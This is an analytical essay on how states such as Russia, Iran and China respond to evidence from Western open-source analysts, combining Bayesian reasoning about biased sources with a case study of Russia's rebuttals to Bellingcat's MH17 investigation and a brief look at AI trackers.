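# Will rival states accept evidence from Western open-source analysts? Russia, China, Iran, North Korea and the case of AI trackers

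## What does it mean for a state to accept an outside analyst's evidence?

On 23 April 2025 the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, published Albright and Burkhard's *New Security Perimeter Around Mt. Kolang Gaz La Secret Nuclear Tunnel Complexes*. The report included satellite images of a wall going up around two tunnel complexes near Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. The same day Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote that Israel and "certain Special Interest groups" were trying to derail diplomacy and that people trying to manipulate opinion would bring "props like scary-looking satellite images", according to Iran International's *Iran says 'scary-looking' satellite images of its sites meant to derail talks*.

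Private groups now publish findings of this kind about weapons programmes, wars and AI development, and the governments they write about often respond by attacking the author. Judging whether such a government has accepted the evidence takes care, because a minister can dismiss it in public while engineers conceal what a satellite photographed.

### Who the analysts are and where they work

Open-source analysts work outside government and draw conclusions from information that anyone can look up or buy. In *Today, Everyone’s a Nuclear Spy* (Defense One, 2019), the political scientist Amy Zegart counted 17 major groups or individuals who track illicit nuclear activity. They range from a Stanford team led by a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory to a coin dealer in Tennessee who maps North Korea as a hobby. *Citizen Monitoring and the Entrenchment of the Nuclear Order* (Al-Sayed,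 2024) describes open-source nuclear analysts as researchers, journalists, activists, or some mixture.

Satellite images are the best-known material that open-source analysts use. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York, a grant-making foundation, the sharpest images most analysts could once afford had a resolution of about one metre, enough to spot an aircraft on a runway but not to tell its type. Several companies now sell images at 25 centimetres or better, and radar satellites work at night and through cloud. Much of the other material is more ordinary. In a chapter for UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, Pavel Podvig and Decker Eveleth list tenders, contracts, shareholder reports, lawsuits, scientific papers, social media photographs and data that people disclose by accident. For example, a fitness app once revealed the locations of military bases around the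 world, and data from a study app helped outsiders identify particular nuclear weapon stores.

The field began with analysts studying their own country's weapons. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American group, opened its *Nuclear Weapons Databook* series in 1984 with a volume on US forces and did not cover Soviet weapons until 1989. American and Russian sellers put spy-satellite images on the market in the early 1990s, and in 1995 the US government released older spy images of its own, which the Federation of American Scientists used to study arsenals around the world. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian, 2023), a report on a Princeton workshop, describes how analysts turned from disarmament by the nuclear powers to countries that might be joining them as the Cold War arsenals shrank. According to the report, unfounded American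 and British claims about Iraqi weapons in the early 2000s then gave analysts a reason to check their own governments' claims too. The methods have since spread well beyond nuclear matters. *Ukraine, Open-Source Investigations, and the Future of International Legal Discourse* (Lahmann, 2022) describes civil society groups using public evidence to counter Russia's pretexts for attacking Ukraine.

Most nuclear analysts work in the United States and Western Europe. Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian attribute this to the distribution of money, technology and political attention. Imagery companies vet their customers for skill and accountability, which favours people who already have both, and an analysis has little effect unless newspapers and officials pick it up. Law probably matters too, since some kinds of citizen monitoring could be crimes in some states. The field may be becoming slightly less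 concentrated. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Reflections from the 2026 FAS Nuclear Analysis Bootcamp*, a 2026 training camp in Montreal drew more than two dozen newer analysts from countries including China, Indonesia, Kenya and Thailand, though American organisations ran it with money from an American foundation.

### From reporting on one's own state to watching others

The idea that private citizens should help verify disarmament dates back to the development of the atomic bomb, and at first it meant reporting on their own countries. In March 1945 Leo Szilard, a physicist on the American bomb project, drafted a memo for President Roosevelt that recalled Germany after the First World War. Germans who told Allied inspectors about breaches of the arms limits had been tried for espionage, because the Treaty of Versailles left Germany's espionage law in force. According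 to a 2009 report by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, Szilard wanted physicists and engineers everywhere to be able to report violations without endangering their families. He returned to the subject in a 1946 essay on inspection.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat introduced the term "societal verification" in 1992. His *Societal Verification* (1993) proposes that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons should require every member to pass a law giving citizens the right and the duty to report violations in their own country to an international authority. Scientists would also act as watchdogs, keeping a register of people with the relevant skills and noting when one of them changed jobs or stopped publishing.

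Rotblat thought people would report a secret attempt to make nuclear weapons, and cited a 1958 poll in six countries in which at least half of those asked said they would. Rotblat acknowledged that all six were democracies. Answering a pollster also carries no risk, but Mordechai Vanunu, an Israeli technician who gave a British newspaper photographs from inside the Dimona nuclear plant, was sentenced to 18 years in prison. States considered a "Rotblat clause" on citizen reporting when they negotiated the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but did not agree to it.

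Rotblat's citizen risked a charge of treason, whereas today's open-source analysts usually watch another country and are accused of serving their own state too well. By 2014, *Redefining Societal Verification*, a report from the Nuclear Threat Initiative in Washington, was using the term "societal verification" more broadly, to cover big data, social media analytics and commercial satellite images. Gastelum's *Societal Verification for Nuclear Nonproliferation and Arms Control* distinguishes mobilising citizens to collect data from observing the data they produce anyway. Observation needs nobody's cooperation, so analysts can do it from another continent, where they are safer than an insider would be but usually know less.

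Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian sympathise with Rotblat but think present practice only loosely resembles his plan. They warn that monitoring may spread distrust if it is no longer meant to help citizens hold their own governments to account. This is a considered worry, but their report draws on a day and a half of discussion and does not measure the effect.

### Verification and the scale of acceptance

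Verification is how the parties to an agreement find out whether the others are keeping it. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025) describes a process with three main parts. States constantly monitor each other, with satellites and other means, whether or not they have signed anything. An agreement may add cooperation, such as declarations, data exchanges and on-site inspections. Then somebody has to judge whether the facts amount to a breach. Patton and Podvig stress that this judgment is political, and that the same facts can lead to an accusation or a quiet consultation, depending on relations at the time.

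How much monitoring alone can establish depends on how open the country is. In 1991 and 1992 Washington and Moscow each promised to take nuclear weapons off their surface ships, with no arrangements for checking. Patton and Podvig treat the American removal as certain, because any outsider can follow US military planning and purchasing. They think Russia probably did the same, but they are much less confident.

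Outside analysts can contribute to the monitoring, but they have no right to inspect anything and their judgement binds nobody. This is also awkward for a state that a think tank accuses, because it cannot show good faith by following an agreed procedure, as it could under inspection, and it often has no duty to reply. In 2021 independent researchers found what looked like large fields of missile silos under construction in China. Beijing neither confirmed nor denied the finding, and Podvig and Eveleth point out in the UNIDIR chapter that no agreement required it to report such construction.

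Acceptance here means what a state does with the evidence. Six responses cover most cases, in rough order of how far the state moves.

| Response | What the state does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Stays silent | China on the silos |
| Dismiss the source | Attacks the analyst's motives or backers | Araghchi on satellite images as "props" |
| Dispute the substance | Calls the claim false or gives another explanation | Araghchi's statement, in the same post, that UN inspectors monitor all of Iran's enriched uranium |
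| Answer with data | Publishes images, figures or documents of its own | Russia showing commercial images of US factories in a dispute over a missile treaty, as UNIDIR relates |
| Change conduct | Stops, moves, hides or opens up the activity | North Korea photographing a warhead in an empty room after an analyst had used objects in an earlier picture to measure a nuclear device |
| Concede | Says that the claim is true | North Korea confirming the sites of its first two nuclear tests, which analysts had located years before |

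Real replies do not fit the table neatly. Araghchi's post combines two responses, and its claim about uranium does not explain what the tunnels are for. Russia was answering the US government, not a think tank, and used its pictures to make a counter-accusation about American industry. Zegart, who tells both North Korean stories in Defense One, adds that nobody knows whether the analyst's work emptied the room.

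A state's silence can mean that the claim is true, that officials think it isn't worth answering, or that their lawyers see no obligation to respond. Changed conduct is almost as hard to interpret. If the state hides the activity better, that suggests someone in the government believed the analyst, but everyone else now knows less than before. For the purposes of an agreement, a change counts as acceptance only if it brings the state closer to compliance or makes the activity easier to observe. The state doesn't have to admit anything publicly, since a government that disparages the analyst and then lets inspectors in has done more than one that admits the facts and continues the activity.

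### Three audiences and the marks of alignment

An outside analyst's evidence has three audiences, and one can accept a finding that another rejects. They are the target state, whose conduct the evidence describes; third states, which have to judge between the target and the analyst's home state; and the public.

Third states often rely on international bodies to judge evidence. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, called on Iran to explain the tunnels on the day of the Natanz report (Tandon, *UN watchdog asks Iran to clarify tunnels but upbeat on deal*, 2025). Iran rebuffed the agency too, according to *'None Of Your Business'* (2025) from FDD, a Washington think tank with a hard line on Iran, so the analysts' nationality cannot have been the only obstacle. International bodies also have doubts about outside evidence. Al-Sayed, Glaser and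 Mian report concern within the UN and among its member states about whether open sources are neutral. The International Panel on Fissile Materials notes that the IAEA has to be careful even with tips from governments, which often have their own agendas.

The public is easier to reach and to mislead. In 2011 a Georgetown University professor and a group of students suggested that China was hiding thousands more nuclear weapons in tunnels than US intelligence had estimated. The claim was wrong, but it made national headlines and prompted congressional hearings, Zegart writes in Defense One.

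Governments in the first two audiences have good reason to ask whom the analyst serves. Perceived national alignment is the belief that an analyst serves a particular state's interests, whether or not this is so. Six things feed it:

- Legal home. An organisation answers to the laws of the country where it registers, and that country's government has some control over what imagery companies in its jurisdiction release.
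- Funding. Few sources of money look neutral to everyone. Even Patton and Podvig, writing for a UN institute, had support from the governments of the Netherlands and Norway, both NATO members.
- Staff background. The contributors to NTI's *Innovating Verification* included people from the US Departments of State, Defense and Energy.
- Choice of targets. A group that studies mainly Washington's adversaries will look like Washington's helper even if every one of its findings is correct.
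- Data supplier. The agency that runs America's spy satellites is a major customer of American imaging companies, whose pictures analysts also buy. Tips can have a hidden origin too: when an Iranian opposition group revealed the Natanz plant in 2002, it was probably passing on what a foreign government had found, on evidence that the International Panel on Fissile Materials calls credible.
- Use by a government. US officials publicly endorsed the Chinese silo findings, and the Pentagon's 2020 report on China's military used images that private researchers had obtained and analysed.

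An analyst controls only some of these marks. A group can publish its accounts or hire abroad, but it cannot stop the Pentagon from citing its work. One person may also have conflicting marks. Podvig, for example, trained in Moscow, works for a UN institute headquartered in Geneva and holds a research post at Princeton.

A state's acceptance of a finding doesn't settle whether the finding is true. In 2015 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an opposition group, tried to wreck the nuclear deal then under negotiation by announcing that a Tehran company had a secret nuclear site in its basement. Defense One reports that an American team under Jeffrey Lewis showed in less than a week that the evidence was false. The group's photograph of a lead door, supposedly there to contain radiation, came from a commercial Iranian website.

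An agreement on AI between the United States and China would run into the same difficulty. AI trackers, organisations that regularly publish measurements or estimates of AI models, chips, data centres or spending, would be an obvious source of evidence. But Beijing may object to trackers that are legally based in the United States or Britain. Podvig and Eveleth, writing about missiles in the UNIDIR chapter, expect a state that enters an arms control agreement to rely only on data providers under its own full control. If the same holds for AI, Beijing might use a Western tracker's figures to raise questions but refuse to judge compliance by them.

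## Why does it matter whose side an analyst seems to be on?

A government may be sensible to discount a report because of who wrote it. Officials can rarely repeat a satellite analysis, let alone one that rests on foreign purchase records, so they have to judge how likely the author would have been to publish the claim even if it were false.

### How far a report should move its reader

Probability theory turns that question into arithmetic. The likelihood ratio is the chance that a source would publish a report if its claim is true, divided by the chance that it would publish the same report if the claim is false. A reader starts with a prior belief, writes it as odds, and multiplies by the ratio (this is Bayes' rule):

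new odds of a violation = old odds × (chance of the report if there is a violation ÷ chance of the report if there isn't)

In an invented example, a third state thinks there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that some country is breaking an arms agreement. An analyst it regards as neutral then reports a violation. The third state assumes that this analyst would report a real violation 80% of the time and would raise a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none. The report is therefore 16 times as likely if there is a violation as if there isn't (80 ÷ 5 = 16), so the odds become 16 to 9, and the third state now thinks there is a 64% chance of a violation.

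Suppose the same report comes from an analyst whom the third state regards as hostile to the accused country. This analyst would report 90% of real violations, but would also report one 60% of the time when nothing had happened. The ratio of these two rates is only 1.5, so the third state's belief that a violation occurred rises to 14%. The hostile analyst catches more real violations than the neutral one, but the false alarms make the report much weaker evidence.

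The third state expects an analyst who usually sides with the accused country to report a real violation only 40% of the time, but almost never to invent one, say 1% of the time. A report from this analyst is therefore 40 times as likely if the violation is real, and it raises the third state's belief in the violation to 82%. Such a report is called evidence against interest because it hurts the side its author is thought to favour.

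| How the third state sees the analyst | Reports a violation if there is one | Reports a violation if there isn't | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a report | Belief after an all-clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 5% | 16 | 64% | 2% |
| Hostile to the accused | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% | 3% |
| Friendly to the accused | 40% | 1% | 40 | 82% | 6% |

A hostile analyst who examines a site would find nothing wrong 10% of the time if there were a violation and 40% of the time if there weren't. That all-clear lowers belief in a violation from 10% to about 3% (last column), almost as low as a neutral analyst's would. A friendly analyst's all-clear lowers it only to 6%. The hostile analyst's all-clear has this effect only if it is published, since silence may just mean that nobody looked.

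Analysts also rarely report evidence that hurts the side they favor. On these figures, an analyst friendly to the accused country would report a violation about 5% of the time, and a hostile analyst 63% of the time. A third state that waited for the accused country's friends to report a violation would usually hear nothing.

A government often doesn't know whom an analyst serves. If it thinks the analyst is equally likely to be neutral or hostile, it should average the two sets of figures. The report then has an 85% chance of appearing if the violation is real and a 32.5% chance if it isn't, a ratio of about 2.6. That raises the government's belief that the violation is real to 23%, compared with 64% for a report from a clearly neutral source. An accused government can therefore remove most of a report's force by raising a plausible suspicion that the think tank behind it works for a rival,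 without having to prove it.

Adding more analysts from the same country helps less than one might hope. Three hostile analysts with independent errors would together raise belief to 27%. But if they all bought the same image and share the same assumptions, their three reports are little more convincing than one.

These percentages are assumed, and in practice the false-alarm rate is the hardest to estimate. Few governments track how often an institute has been wrong, so most guess from its funding, staff and home country. If that guess is bad, the conclusion can be wrong even when the arithmetic is correct.

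### When biased advice is worth having

Political scientists reached similar conclusions by studying leaders and their advisors. In *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), Randall Calvert asked how a rational decision maker should use advice that is imperfect and takes resources to obtain. He assumed that the decision maker wants only the best outcome and knows which way each advisor leans. The advisors have no aims of their own and recommend options according to fixed probabilities, which may favor one option.

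Under those assumptions, a leader who already favours a policy may do best to consult someone else who favours it. That advisor will usually endorse the policy, which leaves the leader's decision unchanged, but an objection is a serious warning. Calvert concluded that in some reasonable circumstances a rational person should seek out sources that share their leanings, though people usually see this habit as closed-minded. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the argument to foreign policy, where a partisan's unexpected recommendation can alert a leader to dangers that a neutral advisor's would not reveal.

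Like Calvert's model, the worked example above treats the analyst as an instrument with known error rates. This is a weakness because real analysts can anticipate how readers will react. An analyst who knows that readers find admissions against interest persuasive might publish a harmless one to make another claim more credible.

Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, reworked Calvert's problem with an advisor who chooses what to say. A leader decides whether to go ahead with a project. If it goes ahead, the leader gets *p* + θ and the advisor gets *a* + θ, where *p* and *a* are their own leanings and θ is equally likely to fall anywhere between −*t* and *t*. If it doesn't, the leader gets zero. Everyone knows both leanings, but only the advisor can see θ.

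The advisor says yes whenever *a* + θ is above zero. The leader therefore learns most from an advisor with *a* = *p*, who says yes in exactly the cases where the leader would have wanted to go ahead. If *a* is below 2*p* − *t*, the leader ignores the advisor. If *p* is 0.4 and *t* is 1, for example, the cut-off is −0.2. An advisor at −0.3 would say no 65% of the time, but the leader would still expect to gain 0.05 after hearing no, and so would go ahead.

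If the "project" is staying in an arms agreement, a government that wants to stay will rightly disregard an analyst who would recommend leaving over a trivial breach, even if the analyst is well informed and sincere. Letterie and Swank also considered a leader who needs parliament's approval. If parliament is sceptical enough, that leader should pick an advisor whose views are nearer to parliament's, even though the advice will be somewhat less useful. By the same reasoning, a government trying to convince third states has reason to cite analysts who are closer to those states than to itself.

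When a leader consults several advisors, each may change what the others are willing to say. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) describes a leader who can hear from a like-minded advisor and from a better-informed but more biased one. As the second advisor's bias grows, the leader may first drop the like-minded advisor, because that keeps the better-informed one truthful. The leader replaces the better-informed advisor only when the bias grows further.

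### Why a neutral go-between may not be believed

Neutrality does not always solve this problem, as Kydd (2003) showed in a study of mediators. *Which Side Are You On?* begins with two examples. In 1982, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig sent an envoy to tell the Argentine leader Leopoldo Galtieri that Britain would fight. "Why are you telling me this?" Galtieri replied. "The British won't fight." Haig's message was true, but he sympathized with Britain and would have had reason to send it even if it were false. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade, where Russian officials warned Slobodan Milosevic to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously. Russia was friendly to Serbia, and Milosevic accepted NATO's terms.

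In Kydd's model, two sides bargain over something that one of them already holds. The holder doesn't know whether the other side is willing to fight for it. A mediator has some information about this, though it may be wrong, and sharing it doesn't itself make the mediator worse off. The mediator loses something if war breaks out, and may also care who gets what.

If the holder believes that the opponent won't fight, it offers less, which makes war more likely. A mediator who cares only about peace therefore always wants to say that the opponent will fight. The holder knows this, so it learns nothing from the warning. A mediator who leans towards the holder also wants to avoid needless concessions, and would tell the holder if the opponent seemed to be bluffing. That makes the mediator's warnings believable. Too much bias makes a mediator unreliable again, because one who cares far more about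 the prize than the holder does would hide a real danger.

Calvert's and Kydd's results are easily confused because both find that bias can be useful. In Calvert's model the advisor can't lie, and bias helps because advice that goes against it is informative. Kydd's mediator is able to lie, but bias removes the motive to do so. The Kosovo case is disputed, and Kydd cites a rival account in which Russia was no longer aligned with Milosevic and the threat of invasion was unimportant.

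Kydd's result applies only partly to open-source analysts. It assumes that the mediator wants a deal and, because there is only one conversation, has no reputation to lose. Neither is true of an analyst who mainly wants to be right. But an organisation whose overriding aim is to preserve a treaty is in much the same position as Kydd's mediator, because it has a motive to report compliance whatever it finds. A government that fears cheating would have reason to doubt those reports, even if the organisation's staff favoured neither side.

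### Experiments on who is speaking

Experiments suggest that people mark down an adversary's ideas more bluntly than the models predict. The psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger called it "reactive devaluation" when people think less of a proposal because the other side made it. In an early experiment, Stillinger, Ross and their colleagues asked passers-by in the United States about a plan for deep cuts in nuclear weapons. When the researchers said that the plan came from President Reagan, 90% thought that it favoured the United States or was even-handed. The figure was 80% when they attributed the plan to unnamed policy analysts, and 44% when they attributed it to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

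*Reactive devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" peace proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) used real proposals from the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Israeli Jews rated their own government's plan less favourably when told it was Palestinian. In a second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought the other side had written it.

These experiments tested proposals, though, and who wrote a proposal is relevant to how good it is. If an adversary likes a deal, it may have seen an advantage in it. A photograph of a missile silo shows the same thing whoever publishes it, so the effect on factual reports could be smaller.

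Satellite images seem to persuade people. In *Private Eyes in the Sky*, Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos (2021) ran survey experiments in which people saw government claims alongside information from commercial satellites. The images shifted opinion, strengthening or weakening the effect of the government's claims depending on what they showed. They had in mind a case from 2018, when President Trump announced after meeting Kim Jong-un that North Korea was no longer a nuclear threat, and within months news reports carried commercial images of thirteen hidden missile bases. In a later article on Chinese missile silos, Milonopoulos and Lin-Greenberg warned that such images may push governments into more confrontational policies if they stir up the public. This work concerns images as a check on what leaders tell their own people, so it doesn't show how a Chinese or Iranian reader would respond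 to the same picture.

Research on election observers comes closer, because it varies who is reporting. In *Who's There?*, Bush and Prather (2018) told survey respondents in Tunisia about observers from different places. Observers made an election more credible only if people saw them as both capable and unbiased. In *Intervener Identity*, Bush and Prather (2022) report the same pattern in the United States and, for part of the sample, in Georgia. This suggests that an institute can't rely on good technical work alone to be believed.

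Some evidence also suggests that support is more persuasive when it comes from an unlikely source. Chapman (2009), in *Audience Beliefs and International Organization Legitimacy*, looked at US presidents' approval ratings around military disputes between 1946 and 2001. Ratings rose more after a supportive UN Security Council resolution if the Council's veto-holding members were further from American preferences at the time. That fits the friendly-analyst line in the table, where a finding persuades because it is surprising. However, this is a historical correlation, and the disputes differed in many other ways.

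Among the states covered here, direct experimental evidence exists only for China, and it concerns foreign criticism rather than technical findings. In *Citizens and Condemnation* (2019), Jamie Gruffydd-Jones found that foreign pressure over women's rights could leave Chinese citizens more satisfied with their government's record, because they came to see the subject as a matter of defending the nation. His newer experiment, in *Who Reads Criticism Matters* (2026), complicates this finding. He first asked Chinese internet users whether they would choose to read a story about American criticism of their government's early response to COVID-19, then compared how the criticism affected those who would and those who wouldn't.

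Less nationalist people were more likely to choose the story, and reading it had little effect on them. Among those who would have skipped it, reading it raised general support for the government and the country but barely changed views of how the government had handled COVID-19. If people also respond to technical reports by backing their own side without changing their minds about the facts, we can infer little from a hostile public reaction about whether anyone disbelieved the evidence.

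### What the accused state already knows

This arithmetic doesn't apply to a government that already knows the answer. If officials in Tehran know what is inside a tunnel, a think tank's report can't change their belief, because their probability starts at 0% or 100% and no likelihood ratio can change either figure. If they deny the report, they are deciding what to concede rather than expressing disbelief, and they would face the same decision if the report came from a neutral country or their closest ally.

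A large state programme is usually known to someone senior, but a foreign report can tell the leadership something new when one ministry hides a programme from another or a company deceives its regulator. Officials may also learn from a report how much outsiders can see.

Conceding can hurt a government even when the accusation is true. An admission can invite sanctions or embarrass leaders at home. It also sets a precedent, since a government that answers one think tank in detail will find it harder to ignore the next. Denial carries less risk, so guilty governments usually deny too, and a denial therefore persuades hardly anyone. Suppose innocent governments always deny an accusation and guilty ones deny it 95% of the time. If a neutral analyst's report had left a third state 64% confident that the accused government was guilty, the denial should lower that only to 63%.

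Attacking the analyst can achieve much more. If the accused government persuades that same third state that the analyst is as likely to be hostile as neutral, belief falls to 23%, as in the example of the undecided reader. The attack needs a plausible basis, such as a defence ministry contract or a director who used to work in intelligence. An innocent government has the same incentive to point these out as a guilty one, so the attack is weak evidence either way.

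Özkaraca and Pratt (2026), in *Blaming the Refs*, tested two ways a government can rebut critical election observers. About 1,000 Kenyan citizens and about 200 current and former US foreign policy officials read a critical report by international observers on an imaginary disputed election in Kenya. Some then saw a rebuttal. In one version, the government attacked the observers' credibility, as Nicolás Maduro did in 2021 when he called European Union observers in Venezuela spies. In the other, it cited a favourable verdict from a friendlier group of monitors. Belarus had that option in 2010, when observers from a bloc of former Soviet states called its election legitimate after the main European mission had found that it fell short of European standards.

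The critical report lowered both audiences' opinion of the election. Neither rebuttal helped with the Kenyans, who knew their own politics. Both worked in part on the American officials, who then thought better of the election, but only the friendly monitors' verdict avoided a backlash in the policies the officials recommended. The group of officials was small, and Kenya is not an American rival, so Russia or China might benefit less from the same tactics. Still, a government that fully believes a report has good reason to attack its author, because foreign officials who can't check the facts may become less willing to punish that government.

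A government that wants a backlash at home against foreign criticism may also find a report from a conspicuously American source more useful than one from a neutral source. Gruffydd-Jones expects leaders who want a backlash to publicise such criticism widely, since it has to reach people who would not have looked for it. According to him, *Global Times*, a hawkish Chinese state-owned tabloid, ran more than a hundred stories over two decades about American criticism of China's human rights.

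A more neutral author therefore wouldn't tell an accused government anything new about its own conduct. The report could still change what the government does, because third states would believe it and denying it would do the government more harm.

The model fits much better when a state is judging its rival, as each party to a two-sided agreement must do in addition to answering for itself. Neither the United States nor China knows what is inside the other's facilities, so evidence can reduce real uncertainty for both, and both have reason to care who supplies it. By Letterie and Swank's logic, each will learn most from analysts who share its outlook, usually its own. But Kydd points out that people who favour one side often know less about the other. Haig had a good idea of what Britain would do because he had worked with British officials for years, but that history also made him useless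 to Argentina as a source.

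## How has Russia answered open-source investigations?

The downing of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 is an unusual case because the Russian government answered open-source analysts point by point and a court later examined much of the same evidence. On 17 July 2014, a missile hit the airliner over eastern Ukraine, where the Ukrainian army was fighting separatists from the self-declared Donetsk People's Republic. It killed all 298 people on board, including 196 Dutch people, according to the Government of the Netherlands in *European Court of Human Rights* (2025). Russia has consistently denied any involvement.

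### How Bellingcat traced the launcher

Eliot Higgins founded Bellingcat in 2014 as a group of volunteers and full-time researchers who work from public material. The group concluded that the missile came from a Buk, a tracked anti-aircraft launcher, belonging to the Russian army. According to Bellingcat, a truck carried the Buk through separatist territory from Donetsk to Snizhne on the day of the attack, and the launcher then drove to a field south of the town and fired.

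The main evidence was photographs and videos that people had posted online. Bellingcat worked out the location of each from landmarks and estimated the time from shadows. Bellingcat's *The Impossible Conspiracy Fueling Russia's MH17 Defence* lists other material that fits the route. Local people wrote about a Buk on social media before the crash, and one described it passing through Torez at 12:16. The Associated Press reported a launcher in Snizhne before the public knew that an airliner had been shot down. A commercial satellite image released in May 2016 shows the convoy at 11:08 on the morning of the crash, close to a spot where someone had filmed it.

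To connect the launcher to Russia, Bellingcat compared these pictures with footage of a Russian military convoy from late June 2014. One Buk in the convoy matched the launcher in the positions of its markings, its burn marks and the damage to its rubber side skirt. Nobody could read the middle digit of its number, so Bellingcat called it "3x2".

Four days after the crash, Russia's defence ministry gave its own account of a video that shows a Buk on a truck, with one missile missing, early on 18 July. The ministry treated the video as genuine but placed it in Krasnoarmiysk, a city under Ukrainian control, citing an address on a billboard. Bellingcat placed it in separatist-held Luhansk and pointed to a resident's sharper photograph of the same billboard, in which no such address appears. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Investigation into the main scenario* (2020) reports that official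 investigators later made their own comparison of the landmarks and also placed the video in Luhansk.

### The foreign ministry's letters of April 2016

On 6 April 2016 Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, spoke of "fakes" and "quasi-evidence" in a statement about Bellingcat. Higgins wrote to ask for examples. The ministry gave none in its first reply, which Bellingcat published with the rest of the exchange. The ministry said Zakharova's remark about working with the Ukrainian authorities referred to the Joint Investigation Team, the official criminal inquiry by the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine.

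The first reply contained one serious argument, that Bellingcat used only one side's sources. The ministry observed that Bellingcat often cited the YouTube channel of the SBU, Ukraine's security service, and wrote that Bellingcat never used information from other sides. Higgins answered that Bellingcat had examined everything in the defence ministry's July 2014 press conference and found it false.

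The ministry was right to be wary of the SBU, which served one side in the war and had a strong motive to blame Russia. An SBU recording that nobody else could check would deserve little weight. But Bellingcat had tested the Russian material before rejecting it, and much of the evidence for the Buk's route came from bystanders. The ministry's complaint therefore applies far more to the phone intercepts than to the videos.

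In a later, longer letter, which Bellingcat published on 22 April, the Russian Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote that social media posts "cannot, under any circumstances, be taken as actual proof" of Russian involvement. It added that the internet does not allow anyone to determine a vehicle's date and route precisely, and that there had never been Russian troops in Ukraine.

A single post is weak evidence, since the person who uploaded it may be lying or mistaken. But the ministry's rule would exclude a video even after several independent checks had confirmed it. Higgins replied that reporters from various news organisations had visited the places in the images and found people who saw the Buk pass at the right times. A forger would also have had to arrange for those witnesses to give matching accounts to the reporters.

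The rest of the letter accused Bellingcat of presenting altered or misleading images as genuine. Bellingcat's *The Russian Ministry of Foreign Affairs Publishes “Their” Evidence of MH17 Fakery* (2016) contains the accusations and Higgins's replies.

| The ministry's objection | Bellingcat's reply | Did the objection hold up? |
|---|---|---|
| The pictures show different trucks, since only one has a spare tyre, and someone lowered the image quality to hide this | The tyre is on the trailer, not the cab, and is visible in the other pictures too | No. A Dutch court later recognised the same truck and trailer on the route to Snizhne |
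| A Ukrainian launcher could also carry the number "3x2" | Agreed, but the match rests on markings, burns and damage | True, but it left the match untouched |
| A Buk's smoke trail cannot be vertical | It can look vertical to a camera underneath the missile's path | No. The court accepted photographs of the trail after experts had examined them |
| A missile in one picture is a Kub, an older type | The picture is a labelled diagram, and the text names the two Buk missiles it compares | No. The identification of the launcher did not depend on it |
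| Soldiers have blurred faces and vehicles have unreadable numbers | Bellingcat hid the faces to protect the soldiers and gave the police an uncensored version | Partly. The police could check the identities, but ordinary readers could not |
| A specialist had rejected Bellingcat's technique for detecting edited satellite images | The technique may be open to dispute, but trees already cleared by July reappear in an image that Russia dated 14 July | Yes against the technique, no against the conclusion that the date was wrong |

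The ministry's best objection was its last, about image analysis, and Higgins did not really defend the technique. Bellingcat's argument depended on many pictures agreeing with one another and with what people in the area had written that day, but in its other objections the ministry mostly treated each picture as if the whole case depended on it.

Higgins ended his reply by claiming that the ministry's examples summarised two posts from a LiveJournal blog called "albert-lex", in places almost word for word. Copying an argument doesn't make it wrong, but it suggests that the ministry had not investigated the matter itself, even though the Russian state was far better placed than any blogger to say where its launchers had been.

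### Russia's counter-experts

The defence ministry had already cited bloggers as an authority. In response to a Bellingcat report on Russian soldiers in February 2016, its spokesman said that "bloggers and experts" had repeatedly debunked the group's work, according to Meduza's *Russia's Defense Ministry rejects new MH17 report by Bellingcat*. After another report that May, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov called Bellingcat's identity "unknown" and therefore suspect, The Moscow Times (2016) reported. The foreign ministry was more careful, saying it would comment once Russian experts had studied the report.

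That September a group of bloggers calling themselves "anti-Bellingcat" published a rebuttal, shortly before the Joint Investigation Team was due to present its first findings. DFRLab's *Kremlin Unleashes Attack Dogs on MH17 Investigation* reported that their technical expert, Mikhail Malyshevskiy, advised the chief designer at Almaz-Antey, the state-owned company that makes the Buk. It also reported that the lead author, Yury Kotenok, ran the press department of a government think tank and had appeared on video in a separatist T-shirt. DFRLab is hardly neutral either, since it belongs to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, but it drew on a Russian newspaper and Russia's own media register. Its article attacks the bloggers' credentials without addressing their technical claims, just as Russian officials had done with Bellingcat. The state broadcaster RT linked to an article about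 the group again in May 2018, according to DFRLab's *#PutinAtWar* (2018).

Almaz-Antey's own account deserved more attention. In 2015 the company said that an older type of Buk missile, the 9M38M1, had hit the airliner after being launched from near Zaroshchenske, which it described as under Ukrainian control. UNIAN's *Russia again fakes evidence on MH17 crash* gives the angles at which the company thought the missile had approached. Russia had earlier given investigators witness statements about a Ukrainian fighter jet, but its own arms manufacturer now agreed that the weapon was a Buk. That left the type of missile and the launch site in dispute, and specialists could calculate both from the damage if the company shared its calculations.

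In May 2018 the Joint Investigation Team traced the launcher to Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade. The defence ministry answered that a number on the missile's engine dated it to 1986 and that Russia had scrapped all its missiles of that age in 2011 (Meduza, 2018). The argument is specific and relevant, but it relies on the Russian army's account of its own stocks. The foreign ministry complained that investigators had ignored Russian radar data, which it called impossible to falsify, according to TASS, the state news agency.

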